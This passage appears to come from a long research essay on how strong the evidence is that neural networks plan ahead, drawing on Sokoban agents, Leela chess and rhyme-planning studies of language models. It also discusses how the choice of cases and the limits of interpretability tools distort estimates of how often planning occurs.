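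These effects are strong and cover the agent's behaviour over a whole level, but they come from 50 designs that the researchers made for the experiment, with a clear choice between two routes. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans and drops bad ones is weaker, because it is mainly examples.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism. The network's internal state consists of 96 channels, each a grid of numbers matching the board. The paper identifies 59 channels that store planned paths, such as "push a box right from here". Erasing what these channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference isn't just due to the number of channels erased.

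They also found the weights that build the plan. Some extend a path one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along the path and erase it so that another route can replace it. If two routes remain, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. These findings explain the mechanism by which the agent drops a bad plan, whereas Bush and colleagues could only give examples of it doing so.

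This kind of explanation can apply to more cases than a graph of one couplet, because the Sokoban network applies the same weights at every square of every level. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe the explanations in the Haiku study, by contrast, as "only valid in their prompt". They used their account to choose which weights to change. Strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 enabled the network to solve a level 40 squares across, though it had trained only on boards 10 squares across. They found the same main components in four other networks trained from different random starting points. Their account is still partial, because they couldn't interpret 21 of the channels.

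### What share of ordinary positions?

Jenner and colleagues kept 2.5% of their puzzles, but Leela may look ahead in far more than 2.5% of positions, since it could easily do so in puzzles that a weaker network also solves. But the puzzles were unusual to begin with. Lichess selects positions in which only one move wins, while in much of an ordinary game a player has several reasonable moves and no forced continuation.

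Razlighi and colleagues ran the chess engine Stockfish on 10,000 Lichess puzzles and recorded how deep it had to search before it chose the right move. The shallowest setting was enough for 7,748 puzzles, and only 462 needed a depth of six or more. The 7,748 may still require look-ahead, because even at its shallowest setting Stockfish follows sequences of captures to the end and judges the result with a network that learned from deeper searches. A simple rule that plays a checkmate, or else the best capture, or else a check, solved only 42% of them. Many puzzles are probably too hard for simple rules but not deep enough to make look-ahead the only plausible explanation for solving them.

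Lin and colleagues come closest to studying ordinary chess. They took positions from rated games and traced which features led the newer Leela network to each of its top two moves. The two sets of features overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to compute rival moves largely separately. They found look-ahead in an individual example, but didn't count how often those features represented future moves. None of these studies measures how often a network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues' method would be hard to use for this, because it needs a known continuation to decide which squares to patch.

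The chess evidence therefore supports the claim that Leela often looks ahead in hard tactical puzzles that it solves. We can reasonably make a broader claim about the Sokoban networks, that they usually plan when they play, because researchers can read plans from the networks on unfiltered levels and erasing those plans ruins performance on levels of medium difficulty. This broader claim is the second of the five that people might mean by "the model plans", the one about a single task.

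### Beyond one game

Leela plays only chess, so it can't be evidence of planning across many tasks. Researchers can measure the breadth of its look-ahead only by how many kinds of chess position it covers.

The results can still count against some general claims, such as that neural networks learn only shallow rules of thumb, or that an agent needs a built-in model of its world in order to plan. One good counterexample is enough to refute either claim, even if the researchers chose a favourable case. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues conclude from their network that AI systems that learn to pursue goals through internal reasoning do exist. A single type of network can support that conclusion, at least if one accepts their description of what the network does.

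It is much harder to draw conclusions about how common planning is in other systems. Researchers use Sokoban because it is difficult to play well without planning. Calculating ahead also helps in chess, and Leela's training may have encouraged it even more than the game does, because its developers trained the network to reproduce the results of a search program that explores future moves. A language model learning from ordinary text isn't given search results to copy at every word. Jenner and colleagues say that their findings don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

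Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a small version of Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different design, but they still consider it an open question whether "a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment".

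## How does the choice of cases distort the picture?

Jenner and colleagues kept only one chess puzzle in forty, and said so. Every other study of planning also selects its cases, though researchers can seldom quantify the selection. A selection effect arises when the selected cases differ systematically from the rest. It can badly distort conclusions about how common planning is, but it doesn't undermine a well-tested case. For example, Haiku planned its "rabbit" line regardless of how researchers chose that couplet.

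### Where selection enters

Researchers usually choose a task where they expect planning. Maar and colleagues picked rhyming and question answering because planning is "particularly transparent" there. Researchers then choose inputs, often only those the model gets right, as Nainani and colleagues did with programming problems. Researchers' tools can also miss plans. Lindsey and colleagues found no planned word in about half of their poems, and couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned or their tools lacked a feature for the plan. Finally, researchers choose which cases to publish. Lindsey and colleagues highlighted cases where they had "managed to learn something interesting", although their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of prompts.

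The researchers had good reasons for most of these choices. Maar and colleagues needed to know what sort of word a model might be planning and where it would appear, and rhymes and short answers make both predictable. Hanna and Ameisen chose tasks that had probably appeared in their models' training data, since models often do better on those. But the same requirements exclude many kinds of plan. Someone writing an essay might intend to concede a point near the end without having chosen any of the words. If a model planned this way, a researcher using the methods of the couplet studies would have no particular word to look for.

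Publication doesn't always favour planning, because what counts as interesting can change. The Haiku team expected improvisation, so planning was the surprising result. A few months later, Nainani and colleagues gave the same couplet to Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and reported that it improvised. By then improvisation was interesting because it contrasted with the Haiku result.

### A formula for the distortion

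Suppose that a share *p* of all tasks involves planning, and that researchers are *w* times as likely to study and report a task with planning as a task without it. Out of *N* tasks, *pN* involve planning and (1 − *p*)*N* do not. If researchers report a fraction *r* of the tasks without planning, they report a fraction *wr* of the tasks with it. The reported cases then consist of *pNwr* with planning and (1 − *p*)*Nr* without. *N* and *r* cancel, which leaves:

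share of reported cases that involve planning = *pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*)

If *p* is 0.1 and *w* is 9, the share is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9), or one half. Planning that occurs in a tenth of tasks would appear in half of the published cases, even if every case were described correctly.

Collecting more cases in the same way wouldn't remove the bias. The share of reported cases that involve planning would stay near one half, even with a thousand cases instead of ten. Researchers could correct for the bias if they knew *w*. When the reported share is one half, the true share is 1 / (1 + *w*), which is 25% if *w* is 3, 10% if it is 9, and about 3% if it is 30. But nobody has measured *w* for planning studies, and the formula also assumes an agreed list of tasks, which doesn't exist.

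The biases multiply, so *w* can be large even if no single bias is extreme. If the choice of task, the choice of inputs and the decision to publish each made planning cases twice as likely to get through, *w* would be 8. A factor can also be less than one, in which case that choice makes planning look rarer. Keeping only correct answers may have this effect.

### When keeping correct answers hides plans

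This practice probably makes planning look more common, since planning presumably helps a model get things right. It can also make the evidence for planning look stronger. Hanna and Ameisen took second lines that Qwen-3 models had written, removed the last word, and had the models supply it again. The models produced a word with the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time from the original lines, but only about 60% of the time from lines written while the researchers were steering towards a different rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen point out that the higher figure is inflated because they used only couplets that the model had rhymed successfully in the first place. The gap is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the original lines set up their rhymes.

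The choice of cases can also have the opposite effect on how common planning looks. Nainani and colleagues went through a benchmark of short programming tasks and took the first 60 that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B could solve. (Instruction tuning is later training that teaches a model to follow requests.) Their method gave a clear result for 24 of these tasks. The model planned on 13 and improvised on 11. They then gave the same 24 to the base version, which hasn't had the later training. It solved all 11 of the improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks.

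If researchers had kept only the 18 problems that the base version solved, the share of planning problems would have fallen from 54% to 39%. In the formula, this filter has a *w* of 7/13, or about 0.54. All six problems that the base version failed were planning problems. The numbers are small, but if the failures had been spread at random among the 24 problems, this would happen only about once in 78 tries. A more serious caveat is that the labels describe what the instruction-tuned version did, and the base version may have solved some of the same problems differently.

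The base version did plan in many of these cases, but sometimes badly. One problem asks for a formula that counts the balls in a triangular pyramid. Both versions planned for a "2" that belongs in the correct formula, but the base version also planned for a minus sign, which led it to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the features for the minus sign, the base version answered correctly. Another problem asks for the largest number that a set of digits can form. The instruction-tuned version planned to sort the digits, but the base version planned towards "max", never sorted them, and failed. A study limited to correct answers would miss plans like these and would tend to suggest that models plan well whenever they plan.

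The chess studies have the same problem. Leela represents the winning continuation in many puzzles that it gets wrong, and the usual filter removes all of these puzzles. They aren't a random subset either. In the broader collection that Sandmann and colleagues used, 57% of the puzzles whose solution Leela found and then dropped involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of those it solved. The filter that Jenner and colleagues used probably raises the share of sacrifices by removing puzzles that a weaker network can solve, but lowers it by removing puzzles that Leela gets wrong.

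### What the tools miss

If a tool detects only a fraction *d* of the plans, and researchers count the rest as improvisation, the share of cases in which they find planning is multiplied by *d*. In the earlier example, where planning made up half of the reported cases, a tool that caught half of the plans would reduce the apparent share to 25%. A tool that caught a fifth would reduce it to 10%, the true share across all tasks. The two biases would then cancel, but there's no reason to expect this, and researchers couldn't tell from the published figures whether it had happened.

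In the programming study, Nainani and colleagues reached no clear verdict on 36 of their 60 problems. The model could have planned on anywhere from 22% of the 60 problems, if none of those 36 involved planning, to 82%, if all of them did. The 54% quoted above comes only from the other 24 problems, and it could be misleading if planning is harder or easier to recognise than improvisation.

A test designed to find one kind of plan may miss others. Nainani and colleagues count a feature as part of a plan only if it promotes a particular later word. When Gemma-2-2B ended its second line with "habit", they found features for sounds such as "et" and for compulsion, but features for "habit" itself mattered only at the last step. They reasonably conclude that the model improvised. But a model that chose the sound of its ending early and the word later could fail this test and still be planning in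 a looser sense. Maar and colleagues steer models towards a whole family of rhymes, so their method could detect such a plan.

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for features that represent sounds, but they had difficulty identifying the right ones automatically. Qwen-3 seems to represent a rhyme such as "-ayed" through separate features for the vowel and the final consonant. To select a feature, they required at least seven of the ten tokens that activated it most strongly to share a starting vowel or a final consonant, among other conditions. They report that most of the features they selected were relevant to rhyme, but that they missed a fair number of others. Any relevant features they missed stayed active when they tried to suppress the old rhyme, and may have made the model look harder to redirect than it was.

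The available tools also limit which models researchers can study. Hanna and Ameisen tested the behaviour of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model but traced circuits only in models of up to 14 billion parameters, because no transcoders existed for the larger one. Nainani and colleagues used a 2-billion-parameter model mainly because feature-finding networks were available for all of its layers. Since Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increases with model size, studies of small models probably make planning look rarer than it is in the models that most people use.

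Tools can also make planning look more common. If Ma and Rui had used only probes, they would have counted three large models as planning at the line break, but patching confirmed just one.

Researchers also choose the settings for their tools. For each pair of rhymes, Maar and colleagues kept the layer and position where steering had the greatest intended effect, and Hanna and Ameisen searched by hand for their steering strengths. This is a sensible way to learn whether a model *can* be steered, but it reveals little about how well steering works at a typical setting. The effect measured at the best setting can also be an overestimate unless researchers measure it again on fresh data, as Sandmann and colleagues did.

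### Earlier warnings about selected examples

Interpretability researchers have worried about this kind of problem for years. A well-known warning is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). The researchers interpreted individual neurons in BERT, an early language model from Google, in the usual way, by looking at the sentences that activated each one most strongly.

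In a collection of online questions, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, the neuron seemed to respond to historical events, or perhaps to sentences that begin with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described people taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Anyone using only one of these sources would have found a clear pattern and probably a convincing label for the neuron.

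Neuron 221 was not unusual, since the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four collections of text. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were top sentences and which were random. Both found one in 80% of the sets for neurons, but in only 14% of the random sets. They also agreed on a pattern in 82% of the sets for random directions in the model's activity, which nobody had reason to think were meaningful. This is partly because each collection covers only a narrow range of English and BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences at the extreme of almost any direction tend to have something in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test their interpretations on several collections.

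Planning studies still label many features this way. Hanna and Ameisen, for example, can count an active feature as planning-related if the planned word appears in five of its top ten texts. Their interventions provide some protection, because whether suppressing a feature changes the article doesn't depend on the feature's label. But an "accountant" feature might have a different role in texts that nobody examined, so its label is a poor basis for predicting what it does on other tasks.

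More recent warnings concern the choice of tasks. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "Streetlight Interpretability", after the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. It argues that researchers have deliberately studied tasks that are simple to define and analyse, which gives a misleading impression of how hard an arbitrary task would be to explain. It adds that attempts to study arbitrary circuits have gone less well, and that papers usually present only the final explanation of a circuit and leave out the hypotheses that failed. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that the field's narrow scope may lead to "cherry-picked" achievements.

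Readers may be unable to detect this selection afterwards. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies explanations that describe how an input would have to change for a model to give a different output. There are usually many such explanations for one output, so whoever provides them can pick a flattering one. The paper concludes that even under strong assumptions about transparency, cherry-picked results can be indistinguishable from ordinary variation. Reproducing the stated procedure can't show that nobody considered and rejected other explanations. The same presumably applies to circuits. Another team could successfully repeat every experiment on the couplet and still not learn how many couplets the first team had tried.

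### What a single case can establish

Single cases can still be useful, depending on the claim and on how the researchers chose the case. The Haiku couplet is enough to refute the claim that language models only improvise, but it is almost no evidence against the claim that they *mostly* improvise.

Social scientists often have only a few countries or organisations to study, so they have long thought about how the choice of cases affects their conclusions. In the 1970s, the political scientist Harry Eckstein recommended choosing cases according to how likely a theory is to hold in them. If a theory fails in a most-likely case, where it should hold if it holds anywhere, that is strong evidence against it. Success in a least-likely case, where conditions are unfavourable, is strong evidence for it. The sociologist Robert Michels, for example, supported his claim that all large organisations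 come to be ruled by a small elite by studying socialist parties, whose democratic ideals should have made such rule unlikely.

To put the same reasoning in terms of probabilities, suppose someone thinks a model is equally likely to plan widely or to plan on only a few favourable tasks. The figures below are invented to illustrate how much each result should change that person's mind.

| Result | Chance if the model plans widely | Chance if it plans on few tasks | Probability of wide planning afterwards |
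|---|---|---|---|
| Plans on a most-likely task | 95% | 80% | 54% |
| Doesn't plan on a most-likely task | 5% | 20% | 20% |
| Plans on a least-likely task | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| Doesn't plan on a least-likely task | 50% | 95% | 34% |

If a model plans on a task where planning was most likely, this hardly changes the probability that it has general foresight, because we would expect it to plan there either way. A failure to plan on such a task is much more informative, as is planning on a task where nobody expected it.

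Rhyming seems to be one of the tasks where a model is most likely to plan. The writer knows roughly where the rhyme must go, and a writer who ignores it until the last word may have no good way to end the line. If rhyming does favor planning in this way, the positive result in Haiku is only weak evidence that it plans in ordinary prose or conversation. The lack of strong backward planning in the Qwen-3 models' couplets should count for more, because it gives us reason to doubt that they plan whole sentences where the need is less obvious.

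But it's debatable how well rhyming fits this description. The Haiku team expected improvisation, so they can't have thought planning was especially likely. Maar and colleagues point out that earlier poetry generators did fairly well with simple tools, which suggests that planning helps with rhyme but isn't essential. The answer also depends on why models learn to plan. If they learn it where it's most useful, couplets are a favourable case. Hanna and Ameisen think that frequency matters too, and couplets are rare in training text compared with the choice between "a" and "an". On that view, a model could fail to plan its couplets and still plan in more common kinds of writing. The negative result is also weaker than it would be with a more sensitive tool, because the rule for finding rhyme features is incomplete.

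So the negative result in the Qwen-3 models is moderately good evidence against wide planning there, but the positive result in Haiku is weak evidence for it. A clear plan in a setting where planning is least likely, such as a casual reply in which no later word constrains the earlier ones, would be stronger evidence than another rhyme.

### Does research have to start with easy cases?

Lindsey and colleagues answer complaints about selection by comparing their method to a microscope, whose value depends on what people discover with it. They note that descriptive science was essential to many breakthroughs in biology. Researchers can't take a representative sample of planning mechanisms before they know what one looks like. The team also argues that finding the right hypothesis is often the hardest part, and that simpler tools can test it afterwards.

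The rhyming studies support this argument. An open-ended search led the Haiku team to the line break, and Maar and colleagues built on that work with a method that needs far fewer resources. Without the couplet result, Maar and colleagues might not have known where to steer the model or what to measure.

Flyvbjerg (2006) defends case studies more strongly in *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research*. He rejects the ideas that one can't generalise from a single case and that case studies are mainly useful for generating hypotheses. Eckstein's reasoning shows how he could be right on both counts, since a well-chosen case can test a general theory. But this only works if the case is chosen for how informative its result would be. The planning studies mostly chose their cases because planning would be easy to see in them. This tends to produce most-likely cases with positive results,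 the least informative combination for a claim that planning is widespread.

Biologists often generalise from a few convenient species, such as fruit flies and mice. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* considers whether interpretability could have its own "model organisms", which would ideally be cheap, open, representative of many other systems, and available in several versions trained from different random starting points. It notes that researchers have mostly used models that meet only some of these criteria, and warns that work on toy models or selected subtasks can encourage methods that fail in more realistic settings. The comparison with biology is also incomplete. Species share mechanisms because they share ancestors, and biologists have confirmed many of the similarities directly, which is part of why they trust results from fruit flies. Two tasks within one language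 model share the same weights, which is some reason to expect common mechanisms, but Maar and colleagues found that the two tasks they studied relied on different circuits.

The appeal to exploration therefore justifies studying and publishing easy cases, but not using them to estimate how often models plan. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make a similar distinction for interventions in general. If changing some internal activity changes a model's behaviour on a set of prompts, researchers can claim an effect under the conditions they tested, but not yet that they have found *the* mechanism for that behaviour or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt. A finding that a model planned a rhyme has the same limits, however carefully the team tested it.

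Researchers doing exploratory work can still help readers judge how selectively they chose their cases. The Haiku team reported roughly how often they found planned words and how often their graphs gave insight. Without those figures, readers would have almost no idea how unusual the couplet might be.

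## Does planning for rhymes appear in other models?

The circuit behind the "rabbit" line comes from one couplet, in a model whose internals nobody outside Anthropic can inspect. Several teams have since looked for rhyme planning in open models, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal, while Nainani and colleagues conclude that planning is not universal. Hanna and Ameisen find that even large Qwen-3 models seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui tested fourteen models and found only one that made much use of rhyme information at the line break.

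The choice of models can't explain all of the disagreement, because three of the studies tested some of the same Qwen-3 models. The measurements agree fairly well. The teams disagree mostly because they counted different things as a plan and looked for it in different places.

### The same couplet in a smaller model

When Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the line about grabbing a carrot, it continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met their criteria for planning at any step of the line. They also searched by hand through the roughly 26,000 features in the circuit for "habit" and found no plan.

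The line reads a bit like improvisation. "A crunchy" would normally be followed by a snack, and "habit" fits the rhyme much better than the meaning. Still, this result comes from one couplet, as did the Haiku circuit. It shows that a model can produce an acceptable rhyme without any plan that this method can detect, but not that Gemma-2-2B always does so.

### Changing the rhyme from the first line

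Maar and colleagues steered models between ten families of rhymes, such as words that rhyme with "night", and had a Claude model write 105 first lines for each family. They used 85 lines from each family to compute the steering patterns and the other 20 for testing. Each of the 23 models then wrote a second line for every test line 50 times, both normally and while the researchers steered it towards another family.

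Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model. Most models then rhymed with the new rhyme family about as often as they normally rhymed with the original one. The clear exceptions were two base models that rhymed poorly even without steering.

Hanna and Ameisen used features instead of averages. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, and smaller Qwen-3 models completed the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter version rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a matching vowel counts as a rhyme. To change a rhyme, the researchers multiplied the activity of the rhyme features at the end of the first line by −3, then added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time.

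Hanna and Ameisen point out that 40% isn't so low for models that rhyme only about 60% of the time without intervention. The comparison is somewhat generous, because they intervened only on couplets that the model had already rhymed. But they clearly could change the rhyme by intervening on the first line, and they call this forward planning, as Maar and colleagues do.

In a later paper, *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) is more sceptical about the steering. Jacopin points out that the steering patterns are nearly thirty times larger in Gemma 2 2B than in Llama 3.2 1B, so multiplying them all by 1.5 disturbs some models far more than others. When Jacopin repeated the steering, Llama 3.2 3B rhymed half as often, but Gemma 2 2B rhymed more often than before.

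The point about size is probably weaker than it looks. Each pattern is the average difference between two rhyme families in that model, so its size depends on the scale of the model's activity, and a large pattern may only mean that the activity is large. Jacopin also steered at a fixed layer about four fifths of the way through each network, whereas Maar and colleagues picked the best layer for each pair of families, which was typically a low one for the last word. Jacopin's result is therefore more a warning about using fixed settings than a failed replication.

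### Is the rhyme word a plan or only a cue?

A bigger problem with steering at the last word of the first line is that it can work even if the model has no plan. Suppose a model improvises its second line and doesn't use the rhyme until the final word, when it attends back to "fright" and chooses a word that sounds similar. If a researcher changes the activity on "fright" to resemble "fear", this model will end its line with a word that rhymes with "fear".

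In one experiment, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines, each pair identical except for the last word, such as "fright" and "fear" or "bliss" and "joy". They replaced the activity on that word, in every layer at once, with activity from the other line. Because everything before the word is the same, this is equivalent to typing the other word into the prompt. Gemma-3-27B then rhymed with the other word in 85% of samples, Qwen3-32B in 76% and Llama-3.1-70B in 75%. These figures measure how well the models rhyme, not when they choose the rhyme.

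Two teams got much the same result but described it differently. Ma and Rui describe Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B as conditioning on the rhyme word. Maar and colleagues take success at the same position as evidence that the model represents a planned rhyme there.

I think "cue" is a better name than "planning", at least for what happens at the word "fright". Planning requires a representation of a later output, and a feature for the "-ight" sound at "fright" may represent only that word.

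The researchers who studied Haiku found a feature for "rabbit" that was active before the word had appeared. That feature can't be a record of the first line, so a stored cue alone doesn't explain their result.

### What the line break holds

The line break is a better place to look because it has no sound of its own, so the model must have added any information about the rhyme found there.

When Ma and Rui replaced the activity at the line break in every layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in 67% of samples, even though the original rhyme word was still there for the model to use. Replacing the rhyme word itself made it switch in 85% of samples. In the other thirteen models, replacing the line-break activity caused a switch in between 0% and 7% of samples.

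The peak of 63% from replacing a single layer has a 95% interval of 48% to 78%, and the rate ranged from 40% to 90% across the five pairs of lines, which is a very small sample. But Ma and Rui also steered the model at the line break, using ten families of rhymes, and succeeded 85% to 95% of the time across the middle layers. Maar and colleagues had independently found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect in only two models, Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B.

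Ma and Rui also traced how information about the rhyme moves through Gemma-3-27B. In the early layers, the rhyme depends on activity at the rhyme word. Around layer 30, this dependence drops sharply, and the rhyme depends on activity at the line break instead. Five attention heads carry most of the information from the rhyme word to the line break. When the researchers changed only what those heads copied, 57% of samples switched rhymes, about nine tenths of the single-layer peak. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

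Probes can be misleading in the smaller Gemma-3 models, because they detect information about the coming rhyme that has no detectable effect on it. Ma and Rui trained probes to predict the rhyme word from activity at either the line break or the first word of the second line. The line-break probes did better in every Gemma-3 model, by 11 percentage points in the smallest and 38 in the largest. Yet replacing the activity at the line break changed the rhyme in none of the 100 samples from the 4-billion-parameter model, and in none from the 12-billion one.

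Jacopin found the same gap in Gemma 2 2B with a larger sample. The prompts were pairs of poems, identical up to the last word of the third line, and the model had to write the fourth. Jacopin replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from the other poem. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 when nothing was replaced. The model matched the original rhyme in only 28% of lines when nothing was replaced, so even a perfect transfer might have switched only about 350 lines, but that is still far more than 11. The activity at the line break did differ between the two poems, so it contained some information about the word before it.

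Jacopin also steered three small models at the line break using features for particular words, and tested one of the models with two different transcoders. In one set of 720 lines from Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line 703 times. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which begins with the injected word "around" and still ends on the poem's original rhyme. Jacopin had selected these features because they promote a word directly, so it isn't surprising that the words appeared immediately. The replacement experiment is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on choosing features.

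The position of an intervention can make a negative result look like a replication. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) first reported finding Haiku's planning site, the line break, in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In those tests, the prompt contained the whole poem except its final word. Steering at the end of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from almost zero to 46%, but by then the model had nothing left to plan. A correction three months later states that steering worked at the end of the prompt and that the line break had no causal effect.

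### Does Gemma-3-27B have a plan at the line break?

Ma and Rui leave open whether Gemma-3-27B normally uses the line break to choose a rhyme, or does so only when someone inserts a different rhyme there. Maar and colleagues stopped the model from attending to the last word of the first line, to the line break, or to both. It still rhymed well when it could attend to either one, but mostly failed when it could attend to neither. This suggests that the line break carries a usable rhyme without anyone inserting it, but that the model doesn't depend on the line break.

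The line break could still hold only a copy of the cue, such as the "-ight" sound, which would explain nearly all the results so far. Maar and colleagues found two signs that it holds something more. In Gemma2 9B, a feature that responds to words rhyming with "night" is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. A feature that only recorded the last sound would presumably be active after both lines. In Llama 3.1 8B, which they couldn't steer at the line break, a similar feature was active on the rhyming words but not at the break.

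The other sign comes from steering towards a particular word rather than just a sound. Maar and colleagues took a first line ending in "tight" and tried to steer the model's choice between "night" and "light". Both words rhyme with "tight", so copying the sound wouldn't favour either. Steering at the line break changed a word's probability by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. The larger model may therefore represent something about the particular word, but the documented test used only one prompt, and a general leaning towards darkness or brightness could have a similar effect.

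None of these studies has found features for a specific rhyme word at the line break in an open model, as the Haiku team did in Haiku. Jacopin checked every feature active at the line break, using one poem for each combination of model, transcoder and rhyme, and found that features pointing to the coming rhyme were no more common there than in the middle of a line. But the check covered only models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. For Gemma-3-27B, the most promising candidate, the evidence comes from methods that don't identify individual features.

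### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

A cue can also function partly as a plan. If a model attends to "brick" throughout the second line and selects words that make an "-ick" ending possible, the upcoming rhyme is shaping the words before it. This backward half of planning is therefore the more demanding test, and the verdicts differ most on it.

Maar and colleagues test for rhyme planning by regeneration. After a first line ending in "brick", for example, a model might write "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete "And stood for years, enduring every". The model no longer has any sign that this is a poem. If it still produces "-ick" words more often than it produces words from the other rhyme families on average, the remaining words must make "-ick" words more likely.

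All the models did better than that comparison. Lines written under steering also led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one, which suggests that steering changed how the lines set up the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

However, part of the effect could come from subject matter. A first line ending in "night" will often lead to a second line about stars or darkness, which is more likely than most lines to end in "light" even if the model did not plan the rhyme. The steered lines are a partial check, because their first lines belong to a different rhyme family from the one being steered toward. But a steering pattern averaged over lines that end in "night", "light" and "bright" might also carry some of their subject matter.

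In a harder test, Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line in place and left the steering on while the model supplied the missing last word of the second line. They tried this with both the original second line and the one the model had written under steering. If the steered line prepared for the new rhyme, the model should have produced that rhyme more often after it. The model produced it about equally often after both versions.

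These results are compatible, even for the same model. In the regeneration test, the earlier words are the model's only source of information about the rhyme, so a slight hint is enough to raise the score. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model can still attend to the steered features at the end of the first line, so it may not need a hint. If the steering limits success, better preparation can't help much either. Words that prepare only slightly for a rhyme would therefore pass the first test and fail the second. Hanna and Ameisen do report a tendency toward preparation in their 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. Running both tests on the same lines would show how much of the disagreement is due to the tests.

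### How far ahead does the preparation start?

The circuits suggest that much of the preparation for a rhyme happens late in the second line. In the "brick" couplet, Maar and colleagues steered Gemma2 9B towards words that rhyme with "rain". The model's preferred ending after "enduring" changed from "every trick" to "sun and rain", so the two versions differ only in their last two or three words. Two attention heads accounted for most of the change. Giving only those heads the activity they have under steering reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect in four couplets. The heads attended to the end of the first line throughout the second, but usually affected the choice of word only towards the end.

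Hanna and Ameisen describe something similar in Qwen-3 models. In one example, the model follows "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". It shows little sign of a plan when it starts the second line. Near the end, features that mark the last few words of a line activate and cause the model to attend back to "stayed", which carries that word's sound forward. On couplets that the models had previously rhymed, suppressing these features cut the rhyming rate to below 20% in all but the smallest model. Strengthening them near the start of the line made the rhyme arrive more than two words early.

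This is close to improvisation, but not quite. In a small minority of couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found that features for a particular word were active early. For example, features for "night" were active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering the rhyme in the two larger models also made their second lines diverge from the originals sooner than random sampling did, so the rhyme can somewhat influence the line before its last word.

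Planning for rhymes can therefore be both "universal" and "seldom far ahead". Rhymes seem to have some influence on the words before them in every model that Maar and colleagues tested, but in most of these models there is little evidence of an ending chosen before the line begins. Such a slight influence would not have met the stricter criteria that Nainani and colleagues used.

Ma and Rui didn't test backward planning. The prompts they list already include the first three words of the second line, and they counted only how the line ended. The evidence that Gemma-3-27B prepares its rhymes comes from Maar and colleagues, who found that steering at the line break scored about as well on their planning measures as steering at the rhyme word. Together, the two studies make Gemma-3-27B the best candidate among open models for planning like Haiku's.

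The table relates these results to the five claims someone might mean by "the model plans." They range from planning on one input (claim 1) and usually planning on one task (claim 2) to foresight in models generally (claim 5).

| Study and model | What counted | Result | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues: Gemma-2-2B | A feature for a specific later word that also changes the words before it | None found in one couplet | None; the model probably improvised on this input |
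| Maar and colleagues: 23 models | Steering changes the rhyme, and the earlier words favour it above chance | Both in every model | More than claim 1 but less than claim 2: each model sometimes prepares for a rhyme |
| Hanna and Ameisen: Qwen-3, 8 and 14 billion parameters | The rhyme can be changed, and the new words make it easier to reach | About 40% changed; the new words gave no clear help | At most claim 1, for short phrases in a few couplets |
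| Ma and Rui: Gemma-3-27B | Replacing activity at the line break changes the rhyme | 63% at the best layer | The forward half of claim 2, from five pairs of lines |
| Ma and Rui: thirteen other models | The same | 0% to 7% with all layers replaced | None; evidence against a plan at the line break |
| Jacopin: Gemma 2 2B | The same | 0.9%, against 0.3% with nothing replaced | None; evidence against a plan at the line break |

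Claim 2 depends on how often a model plans its rhymes, which an above-chance average doesn't show. A model that planned a fifth of its rhymes and improvised the rest could easily beat chance. The evidence also can't support the higher claims, because every row is about rhyme, and adding models extends the evidence to more models but not to other tasks.

### Does size explain the difference?

Larger models do better on most of these measures. Hanna and Ameisen found that both halves of planning improve with size, with the forward half improving first. Maar and colleagues found higher scores in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. This trend alone doesn't establish that Haiku plans its lines because it is bigger than most of the open models, or that any large enough model would do the same.

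Use of the line break is less clearly related to model size. Gemma2 9B uses it, but the larger Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-70B don't. Tokenization might matter, since the Gemma models treat the comma and the line break as separate tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 merge them into one. But it can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them but don't use the line break. Ma and Rui don't explain why Gemma-3-27B is different, and the reason could be something in its training.

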